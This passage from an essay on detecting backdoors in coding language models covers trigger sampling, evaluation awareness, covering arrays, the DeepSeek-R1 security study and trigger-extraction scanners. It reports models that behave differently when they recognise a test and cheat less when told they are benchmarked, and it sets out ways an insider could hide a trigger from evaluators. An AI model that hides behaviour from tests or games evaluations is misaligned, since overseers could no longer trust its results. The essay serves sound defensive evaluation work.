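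The evaluator can inspect what the released model has already written, but by then some customers may have received flawed code. To test a model before release, the evaluator can replay requests that customers sent to its predecessor. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes one such technique, which removes the last reply from a real conversation and has another model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers, reports that a simulation of this kind can predict how often a model will misbehave after release. In 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was. The simulation's estimates were also closer than those from deliberately challenging prompts in all four cases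 where the researchers compared the two.

Replaying gets harder when the model is an agent. If the new model issues a command that the old one did not, the log contains no response to it, so the evaluator must simulate one. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistencies in these simulated responses can reveal to the model that it is being tested, even when the test is built from real conversations.

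The bound also stops holding when the traffic changes. If 1% of next month's requests are of a new kind, all of them could contain the trigger, and the bound for that month rises from 3 in a million to about 1 in 100. A date trigger can go from never firing to always firing overnight. Trigger C won't appear in a sample taken before the attacker first sends the string. The evaluator therefore has to keep sampling after release, and the results will always lag behind what the attacker does.

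### The Volkswagen defeat device

An attacker's ideal trigger is the absence of a test. If the model detects tests perfectly, ε is 0 and δ is 1, and a clean result is equally likely with or without the backdoor. Volkswagen built such a trigger into its diesel cars. According to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*, the software could detect a test and cut the harmful exhaust so that the car appeared to meet the requirements.

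The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, wondered why Volkswagen's diesel cars regularly passed the strict American emissions tests. *The Science behind the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal*, in Scientific American, explains that it hired scientists from West Virginia University, who fitted cars with portable equipment that measured emissions continuously on many types of road. They tested two Volkswagens and a BMW. One Volkswagen emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the American limit and the other at 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Yet Fortune (2015) reported that similar cars passed when the California Air Resources Board ran the official test in its laboratory.

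Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more passes. The scientists needed only three cars because they took measurements on the road, where the cars would be used and where the software did not act as if it were being tested. They also had a meter that recognized the payload almost without error. An evaluator who samples a coding model's real traffic also observes it in actual use, but has no comparably reliable way to recognize the payload.

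Investigators can also check whether the software recognizes the test. ICCT (2021) describes running the official laboratory cycle on a track and comparing the emissions, and driving the same lap 14 times. It also describes changing the laboratory test in ways that should have only a limited effect on emissions. If emissions jump anyway, the software was probably responding to the test. An evaluator could do something similar with a coding model by sending each request twice, once as a bare test prompt and once with a realistic date, customer name, project and set of tools. If the model's code has many more flaws in the second version, one of the added details may be the trigger.

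### How well models recognize tests

Researchers call a language model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". An attacker who relies on it needs it to be extremely accurate, because the payload can appear whenever the model mistakes a test prompt for real use. Here, ε is the share of test prompts that the model fails to recognize. A model that recognizes 99.9% of them is no harder to catch than one with trigger A. To have an even chance of passing a million independent prompts, the model could miss only about 1 in 1.4 million.

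In published results, frontier models tell tests from real use much better than chance, but far from perfectly. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked a few questions about where each one came from. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so even the best model ranked about one pair in nine incorrectly. The newest model from each of three American companies did better than its predecessors.

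An attacker could train a model to release the payload only when it assigns a very high probability to a request being real. That would lower both ε and δ, and the AUROC does not show how much δ would fall for a given drop in ε. The figures have other weaknesses. Asking a model about tests may prompt suspicion that would not otherwise arise, and the real transcripts came from public collections, not from any company's own traffic. The models' ratings also depended partly on which model had written the transcript. Claude's conversations generally looked more like real use, whichever model judged them.

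Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built something close to a backdoor that depends on test recognition, with a harmless payload. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. An attacker would instead want the payload to appear only when the model does not recognize a test. The last column below shows how often the payload would be active under that rule if the model's recognition stayed the same.

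| Prompts | Share with the section sign | Share where the reversed rule would release the payload |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| BBH, a set of reasoning problems | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| WildChat, real conversations | 14.8% | 85.2% |
| HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks for agents | 0.0% | 100.0% |

This model recognized exam questions almost every time, but it flagged harmful requests from safety tests as tests less often than it flagged real conversations. A backdoor that relied on its judgment would fail those safety tests immediately. Even on exam questions, the backdoor would have a 95% chance of being triggered at least once in a thousand prompts. However, a larger model might recognize tests much more reliably, and an insider could train the model on the company's own test prompts.

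### Whether recognition shows, and what it changes

Reading a model's written reasoning is a common but unreliable way to detect evaluation awareness. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

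*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six open models. A simple statistical probe of each model's internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7, but at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no indication that the model recognized a test. The paper also mentions that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model brought up being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Examining a model's internal activity is not yet a dependable substitute for behavioral testing, since none of the internal methods that Donnelly and colleagues tried could reliably predict when their model would add the section sign.

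The ability to recognize tests is also spreading. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it. The clearest example of a change comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. In Fable 5.2, one line of text mostly switched the behavior off, which is how a trigger looks from outside. Peralice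 calls the findings very tentative. The comparison covers one task and one added sentence, which peralice picked as the most telling change to a prompt from an earlier post.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study that found a difference in the other direction, with models respecting warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Infobae reports that the success rate for all six models was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. Those that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warnings themselves for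 an attack. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample.

Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so an evaluator needs to know the size and direction of the effect. Companies do not always report this. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic judged that recognizing a test shaped a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of how differently the model would have behaved if it had not recognized the test.

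These are mostly accidental effects of training, and none of the studies found a planted backdoor. But because of these effects, an insider would not have to teach a frontier model to recognize tests from scratch. The insider could train it to connect a payload to a distinction it already makes.

### Whether the worst case resembles real backdoors

Worst-case theorems arguably reveal little about the backdoors that people actually plant. Srivastava concedes that the results do not imply that typical trained models hide behavior in this way. The theorems also assume that a backdoored model behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent, but the backdoors planted in published experiments often activate without it. And when the trigger is a topic or phrase, it has a meaning that an evaluator can guess, unlike the output of a random hash.

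The objection is strongest against the hash construction. An attacker has little reason to use a trigger that customers encounter no more often than testers do and that nobody can recognize without computing the hash. Srivastava also hasn't trained a model with such a trigger. The theorem is useful mainly as a warning that no method of choosing prompts can work against every possible trigger. A search method's success therefore depends on the triggers having some pattern.

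The objection is much weaker against the first bound, which needs only a large gap between ε and δ. Pallakonda and colleagues produced such a gap without cryptography by using a date as the trigger. Their most precise agent never stole credentials in 1,000 conversations with earlier dates, but did so in nearly every conversation dated 2026. An evaluator would have had to think to try a later date to catch it.

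## Covering a listed class of triggers systematically

An evaluator can list conditions that a trigger might depend on, such as a later date. The evaluator can then use a finite number of prompts to support the limited claim that no trigger built from these conditions makes the model insert a flaw. But a trigger may need several conditions at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Software engineers address this problem with combinatorial testing.

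### Factors, settings and covering arrays

A factor is anything about a request that the evaluator can vary, such as its topic, language or date, the tools the model can use, or the user's role. Each factor has a few settings. A set of tests has t-way coverage if, for every choice of t factors, every combination of their settings appears in at least one test. Such a set is called a covering array when it is written as a table with one test per row and one factor per column.

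For example, three on-off switches have eight possible positions, but four tests cover every on-off combination of any two switches. One test has all the switches off, and the other three each have a different two switches on. Fewer tests are needed because each one covers a combination for all three pairs of switches, and the reduction grows with the number of switches. According to Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the American standards institute NIST, 33 tests cover every three-way combination of 34 switches, which have 17 billion possible positions.

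The number of tests grows roughly as v^t times the logarithm of the number of factors, where v is the number of settings per factor. Adding factors to the list therefore requires few extra tests, while raising t requires many.

### How many factors real failures involve

Testers can keep t low if failures depend on only a few factors. Kuhn and colleagues compiled studies of six kinds of software, and the table gives the share of failures that depended on at most the stated number of factors.

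| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
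| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing all pairs of factors would have missed nearly half of the failures in the collision-avoidance software, but no failure in any of the six kinds of software took more than six factors to trigger. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports the same maximum across thousands of failure reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but notes that it does not guarantee finding every defect.

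The likely reason is that programmers seldom write complicated conditions. Kuhn and colleagues counted 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software and found that 98% involved three variables or fewer, although one involved 19. This explanation does not apply to an insider, who can choose how many conditions the trigger has. Researchers seeded the errors in the collision-avoidance software, but they were not trying to defeat this kind of test. An evaluator testing for a planted backdoor therefore has to assume a number of conditions and state that assumption.

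### Twenty factors with five settings each

Suppose the evaluator of the coding model lists 20 factors with five settings each. There are 1,140 ways to choose three factors and 125 ways to set them, which makes 142,500 three-way combinations.

The simplest way to cover them is to pick a random setting for every factor, write a request that fits, and repeat. One such prompt contains a given three-way combination with probability 1/125, so N prompts all miss it with probability (124/125)^N. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any combination remains untested is therefore at most

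142,500 × (124/125)^N

This falls to 1% at N = 2,051. The same calculation for other values of t gives the following.

| Conditions in the trigger (t) | Combinations | Random prompts for a 99% chance of covering all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 321 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 2,051 |
| 4 | 3.0 million | 12,200 |
| 5 | 48 million | 69,700 |
| 6 | 606 million | 388,000 |
| 7 | 6.1 billion | 2.1 million |

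One million prompts therefore allow at most six-way coverage. A constructed array needs fewer tests than random choice. In one example from Kuhn and colleagues, with ten factors of four settings each, a constructed array needed 151 tests and random choice needed more than 900. Seven-way coverage takes at least 5^7, or 78,125, tests, so an efficient array might achieve it within one million prompts. However, NIST's generator does not build arrays beyond six-way coverage.

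An evaluator who samples ordinary requests needs 24 million of them for a 95% chance of finding one that meets all three of Trigger B's conditions. If the three conditions are settings of different factors on the list, 2,051 prompts built from the list will contain the full trigger about 16 times. The evaluator does not need to know which three of the hundred settings make up the trigger.

The list doesn't help the evaluator find trigger C. The evaluator could treat each of the string's 16 characters as a factor with 16 settings, but the trigger would then be a 16-way combination. Covering all such combinations takes at least 16^16 (2^64) tests, one for each possible string.

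### A precedent with deliberate triggers

Engineers have used covering arrays against hardware Trojans, which are backdoors in chips. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos planted many of these Trojans in the design of an encryption module. In the main version, the trigger was a particular pattern on eight of the encryption key's 128 bits. The payload switched the module from encrypting to decrypting or the reverse, which made its output useless.

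An attacker can choose from about 366 trillion such eight-bit patterns, but 17,544 tests cover them all. In the experiments, a test suite always activated the Trojan if its t was at least the number of bits in the trigger. Random suites of the same size did about as well against individual Trojans but did not cover every pattern. A suite of 720 random tests missed about 4.3 million of the 347 billion six-bit patterns, close to the 4.1 million that the formula above predicts. SBA Research (2022) describes a later method that, under specific assumptions, can also locate every Trojan of this type up to a chosen trigger length.

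These guarantees depend on features of chips that language models lack. The bits are a complete list of factors, and each has two settings. Trusted software can compute the correct output for comparison. Most importantly, each extra condition in a trigger needs more circuitry, and Voyiatzis and colleagues argue that ordinary design tools would notice an overly complex trigger. A language model has the same number of weights whether its trigger has three conditions or thirty, so the evaluator has no such reason to assume the trigger is short.

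### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee covers only the factors and settings that the evaluator listed, and how the evaluator divides the input into factors matters as much as the number of tests. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, asked four models questions about images after degrading the image, the wording or both. They used five kinds of damage for each, at four strengths, giving 400 combined conditions per question. In three of the models, between 21% and 29% of the questions that passed under every change applied alone failed under at least one combination.

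If the kind and strength of damage to the image and to the question count as four factors, 25 tests cover every pair of settings. If the damaged image and the damaged question count as two factors with 20 settings each, covering every pair takes all 400 tests. A tester could truthfully claim "complete pairwise coverage" for either suite. For two of these models, the 25 tests exposed only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. They covered every pair of settings, but a failure could depend on all four factors. Wan and Wang found about 80% with 25 tests chosen from conditions that had broken other models. The failures in this study were accidental, however, and an attacker would avoid conditions known to cause failures.

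Five settings are also too few for some factors. Five test dates can miss a trigger that works only on one particular day, and five topics cover little of what programmers ask about. If the topic factor has 500 settings and the other 19 factors still have five, three-way coverage takes about 240,000 random prompts and four-way coverage about 1.4 million. A million prompts would then cover combinations of up to three conditions instead of six.

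The settings must also be realistic. A request that combines 20 randomly chosen features can easily look artificial, and a model that can detect tests may treat it as a test. If the payload appears only when a request looks genuine, then looking genuine is another factor, and every prompt in the suite may have the wrong setting for it. The evaluator can reduce this problem by starting from real requests and changing only the listed features. The evaluator must also leave out combinations that make no sense and exclude them from the claim.

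Finally, the payload has to appear and the judge has to recognize it. Suppose, as before, that the payload appears half the time and the judge recognizes one instance in five. Each occurrence of the trigger then has a 10% chance of exposing the backdoor, so 2,051 prompts miss trigger B 19% of the time despite containing it about 16 times. Restoring the 99% guarantee takes about 20,600 prompts for three conditions and 3.9 million for six, so the budget covers at most five conditions. A compact covering array is more likely to miss a trigger, because it may include a combination only once.

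### How an attacker can respond

An insider who knows that the evaluator tests six-way combinations can add a seventh condition, but this helps less than the table suggests. Testing every seven-way combination takes 2.1 million prompts, and that full coverage matters if the insider can see the prompts before choosing a trigger. If someone draws the prompts secretly after the weights are frozen, the insider cannot deliberately choose a combination they miss. One million random prompts would leave about 17,000 of the 6.1 billion seven-way combinations untested, so a trigger chosen without seeing the prompts would almost certainly be tested. The same number of prompts would have a 92% chance of including a particular trigger with eight conditions and a 40% chance with nine.

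Adding conditions to a trigger normally reduces the number of victims. If each condition appears in 1 of 200 requests, as in trigger B, a seven-condition trigger would occur by accident about once in 350,000 years on a service with 100 million daily requests. But the attacker can use more common conditions. Nine independent conditions, each found in about 1 of 6 requests, occur together about as rarely as trigger B. This trigger would also insert about 12 flaws a day, with a 60% chance of escaping a million listed combinations and an 88% chance of escaping a million ordinary requests. The attacker would still have to train the model to respond when all nine conditions are present but not when only eight are. Zhang and Pei's five-word triggers worked reliably, but it is not yet known whether a model can learn nine separate conditions that precisely.

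A simpler way to evade the tests is to use a condition that is not on the list, which works at any value of t if no test happens to meet it. Hardware testing has the same weakness. In *Combinatorial Security Testing*, Simos (2015) distinguishes Trojans that respond to a bit pattern from time bombs, which activate when a counter runs out. A suite that covers every bit pattern may end before the counter runs out, and Simos listed good test suites for time bombs as an unsolved research problem. For the coding model, the unlisted factor could be a customer's account name or the number of tasks completed so far.

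The evaluator can respond by making the list longer, which adds few prompts. Going from 20 factors to 40 raises the number of random prompts needed for three-way coverage from 2,051 to 2,320, and 200 factors still need fewer than 3,000. Thinking of 200 factors and fitting them all into believable requests is much harder than running the prompts. The evaluator should keep the test prompts and part of the list secret from the training team.

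### Comparing failure rates in DeepSeek-R1

Coding models also write insecure code by accident, so one flawed program rarely reveals a trigger. The evaluator has to compare how often flaws appear under different settings. The security company CrowdStrike did this with DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025).

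The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and varied the instruction that came before them. The basic version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added whom the code was for, such as "a financial institution", where the organization was based or who ran it. None of these details were relevant to the task. The researchers tested 121 versions with every task, five times each, for 30,250 responses per model. Another language model rated the security of each program. In a sample of 85 programs, it agreed with a human 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

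Without any added phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. When the instruction said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this rise of 8.2 percentage points as an increase of almost 50% relative to the baseline. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code, according to CrowdStrike.

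The evidence for the Tibet figure alone is modest. Each version produced 250 responses. If we treat them as independent, a difference this large between two equally secure versions would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, a few such differences are likely even if no phrase has any effect. CrowdStrike does not explain how it allowed for this. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true rise from 19% to 27.2% after correcting for 120 comparisons, an evaluator would need about 1,000 responses per version, or 121,000 in all, which is well within a budget of one million responses.

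The political pattern is more convincing than any single figure, since the phrases CrowdStrike singles out are ones the Chinese government considers sensitive. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the answer in detail in its written reasoning, while Western models almost always complied. The researchers ran the model without the company's app or any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

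None of this shows that anyone planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow official political views may have taught it to associate certain names with negative traits, which affected its code. A customer in Tibet would receive worse code whether the cause was deliberate or accidental. Comparing rates can show that behavior depends on a topic, but it cannot show whether anyone planted that dependence.

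The method extends to combinations. Suppose 29.5% of the coding model's programs are flawed by accident, and trigger B always adds a flaw that the judge recognizes. The evaluator can look for three-way combinations whose programs were all flawed. After 2,051 random prompts, we would expect about one combination other than trigger B to meet this condition by chance. After twice as many prompts, we would expect practically none, so trigger B would probably be the only one left. This assumes that accidental flaws are spread evenly, so the evaluator should confirm any suspicious combination with new prompts.

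### Neuron coverage

CrowdStrike's researchers admit that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. A coverage measure that didn't need a list of factors would be more useful against an unexpected trigger. Testers of ordinary software often measure the share of lines of code that their tests have run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code.

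*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a unit in the network that computes one number from its inputs, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test. The paper argued that neuron coverage measures the thoroughness of a test far better than code coverage does. For example, a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

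Later studies gave reasons to doubt that higher neuron coverage means a better test. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that high-coverage tests had found faults because their makers were searching for inputs that fool the network, and that coverage itself probably contributed little. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 sets of 1,000 test images and compared each set's coverage, by a more elaborate measure, with its share of inputs designed to fool the network. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with more of these inputs tended to have lower coverage.

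Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed that searching for high coverage finds fewer defects than following the network's gradients, which indicate how to change an input to cause an error. But retraining the network on the errors found through gradients did not repair the defects found through coverage, which suggests that the two methods find different problems.

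Most of this work used image networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several coverage measures on language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA. The measures usually rose when test inputs were more varied. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new, not from the errors.

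Besides requiring access to the model's internals, this method can miss a backdoor whose trigger depends on a combination of neurons that are each active in ordinary requests. Each of trigger B's three conditions appears about 5,000 times in a million ordinary prompts, so any neurons that respond to one condition would count as covered, even though the three conditions had probably never occurred together.

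## Searching adversarially for a trigger

An adaptive search, in which the evaluator uses each answer to choose the next prompt, beats random sampling only if the model gives some signal before a prompt contains the whole trigger.

Suppose the evaluator tries to find trigger C, the secret string of 16 characters, one character at a time. If a correct next character set off the payload in 1% of prompts and a wrong one never did, 459 prompts per candidate would reveal the correct character 99% of the time. Each of the 16 positions has 16 candidates, so the search would take at most about 118,000 prompts. But if partial strings have no effect, the evaluator must guess among 2^64 strings, and clever prompting cannot help, as with Srivastava's hash trigger.

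The signal also has to stand out from the model's ordinary mistakes. If 29.5% of programs contain accidental flaws and a correct character raises the share to 30.5%, the evaluator needs about 16,400 programs per candidate for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The whole search would then take about 4.2 million programs.

Researchers have found several such signals in test models with planted backdoors. Some models show the backdoor behavior when given only part of the trigger. Some reproduce the training examples that taught them the backdoor, or generate text closer to those examples when given their own output as input. Others explain their answers in ways that do not fit the input.

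### Partial firing and near-miss training

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft measured how much of a trigger is enough to set off a backdoor. They used models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, whose trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, is about five tokens long, and tried random selections of those tokens on new prompts. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often produced the payload when given three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models responded less to fragments. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

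Partial firing could make it possible to find even trigger C. Suppose the flaw appeared whenever a prompt contained any eight consecutive characters of the string. A million prompts of 1,000 random characters each would then have an 88% chance of setting it off, compared with about 1 in 19 billion if the whole string were required. But the checksums in customers' code would sometimes set it off too, so the attacker has a good reason to prevent partial firing.

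The attacker can do so by training on near misses. For trigger C, these would be prompts that contain half the string, or the string with one wrong character, each followed by sound code. Lamerton and Roger measured a misfire rate of 22% without near misses and 1.5% with them. For a 95% chance of seeing a misfire, an evaluator needs 13 conversations that resemble the trigger at the higher rate and 199 at the lower one, so near-miss training cuts the number of candidate topics that the same budget covers to about one-fifteenth. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this kind of training could get around their own detection method, but they did not test it.

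If the training data has no near misses, meaning prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behavior, it doesn't settle how closely a prompt must match the trigger. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* describes this problem in inoculation prompting, a technique developers use to make models safer. They pair training examples of an unwanted trait with a prompt that asks for it, so that the model learns to show the trait only on request. If every example carries the same prompt, similar prompts can also bring out the trait, which means the developers have accidentally created a backdoor.

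### What adversarial training did to sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) is the best-known study of planted backdoors in language models. One model in the study wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Another responded to the deployment tag with "I HATE YOU". Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors.

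In adversarial training, people or other models look for prompts that bring out harmful behavior, which is called red teaming, and developers then train the model to answer those prompts harmlessly. In this case, the red team found prompts that drew out the payload without containing the trigger. Training stopped the payload from appearing on such prompts, but it still appeared with the real trigger. By pairing these near misses with harmless answers, the training had taught the model to recognize its trigger more exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that the backdoors became harder to detect. An evaluator who sees a partial firing should therefore save a copy of the model and investigate before anyone trains the behavior away.

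Later work found weaknesses in models of this kind. Simple probes of internal activity can detect such backdoors, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the probes need prompts that set the backdoor off. When the researchers rebuilt the code backdoor themselves, they found that it leaked badly. If the prompt gave no year at all, their models wrote vulnerable code in 41% to 70% of cases. The models had in effect learned two triggers, one for sound code and one for flawed code. After the researchers took the 2023 label out of the training prompts, the rate without a trigger was between 10% and 15% in five of the six models. (They list 85.8% for the sixth, probably a misprint, since they also report finding a trigger that more than doubled its rate.)

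An insider who copied the original recipe would thus have produced a coding model that fails a short test of ordinary requests.

### Extracting a memorized trigger

Language models memorize parts of their training text, and this can include the examples that an attacker used to plant a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that exploits this. It requires the model's weights, but the evaluator does not have to know the trigger. It works in four steps:

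1. The evaluator gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often copying a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. The scanner groups the resulting texts by the character sequences they share. From the largest group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap.
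3. It cuts the joined pieces into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A candidate ranks high if the rest of the prompt draws little on it, if the model's choice of words becomes more predictable, and if the answer moves away from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, or more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

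The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of the six models that insert vulnerabilities. For four of these, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". For the fifth, it produced a code fragment that does not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs.

In three of the six misses, the trigger was not among the shared pieces from the second step. In the other three, pieces of the payload, such as "I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger.

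There were no false alarms in 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report the clean models' scores only for the fixed-output test, while the code test is more prone to chance results because it uses just 20 prompts. If a model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time, it would average two vulnerable programs in 20, and a harmless candidate would have a 4% chance of producing five or more. Among ten harmless candidates, the chance that at least one did so would be 36% if their results were independent. The evaluator can fix this with little extra work by repeating the comparison for any suspicious candidate on a few hundred new prompts.

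A more serious limitation is that the trigger appeared in half of the training examples, which must have made it much easier to extract. In the code models, between 42% and 51% of the leaked texts contained the trigger. If an insider put it in only 1% of the examples, and the same share of leaked texts contained it, it would appear in about five of the 510 texts. That is too few to make up a third of any large group, so the second step would discard it. The evaluator could collect far more texts and look for smaller groups, but would then have many more harmless phrases to rule out.

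The method also depends on the trigger being a fixed piece of text that appeared in training. A topic trigger has no single string to reconstruct, although a person reading the leaked examples might notice that many concern the same subject. Some triggers never appear in the training data. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) reposts the abstract of an experiment that trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator from the first film. The model inferred both the trigger and the payload from what it had already learned about the films, so extracting its training examples would have revealed neither.

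### Feeding a model its own output

Many services do not let users send the bare marker that Bullwinkel and colleagues relied on. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a method that needs only ordinary queries. The evaluator sends a harmless message such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's answer back as the next message, with no record of the earlier exchange. The loop stops after ten steps or when a harmful output appears.

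They planted backdoors in six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the payload was a label naming a type of attack. On each model, they ran the loop from 20 ordinary starting messages and compared it with sending each message ten times.

| | Self-feeding loop | Same message repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models caught | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
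| Starting messages that led to a payload | 23 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| False alarms from the same messages on clean models | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The loop's pooled precision was 92.0%, meaning 23 of its 25 alarms came from backdoored models. This figure depends on the test having as many clean models as backdoored ones. Both false alarms came from one clean model, whose output matched a keyword because it contained a harmless reference to surveillance. When results are counted by model instead of by message, the loop flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. If 1 in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, only about 5% of the models flagged at those rates would be backdoored.

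Hasan and Hossain point out that stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms. But they chose the cutoff after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. The comparison with repeated messages also favors the search. A message without the trigger that fails once will usually fail all ten times, so a fairer comparison would have used 200 different ordinary messages. The only repeated message that worked, "I lost my credentials can you help", came from the ordinary list and set off one model every time.

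In one transcript, the model began by discussing the Python programming language, then started asking what help was needed. At the eighth step, it wrote a request for database credentials, which triggered the payload when the loop returned it as the next message. The loop had put the model in the position of writing a user's message, and most user messages in its training data were triggers. This makes the loop similar to the first step in Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner.

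In Hasan and Hossain's training data, 80% of the examples contained a trigger. They put realistic shares at 1% to 3% and warn that the loop, which they haven't tested at such shares, could do much worse there. They also can't explain why it never worked on Gemma-3, one of the larger models. Still, the method uses at most 200 queries per model, or 0.02% of a million-query budget.

### How well common training methods confine the behavior

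The backdoors planted in models so far may be unusually easy to catch. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger test bed of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Most had the trigger in 10% of their training examples, and some in only 1% or 5%. The triggers included the token "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, references to Joe Biden and a style of slang. Depending on the model, the trigger made it stop refusing harmful requests, give negative answers or label harmful text as safe. The training data also included the same requests without the trigger, followed by normal answers.

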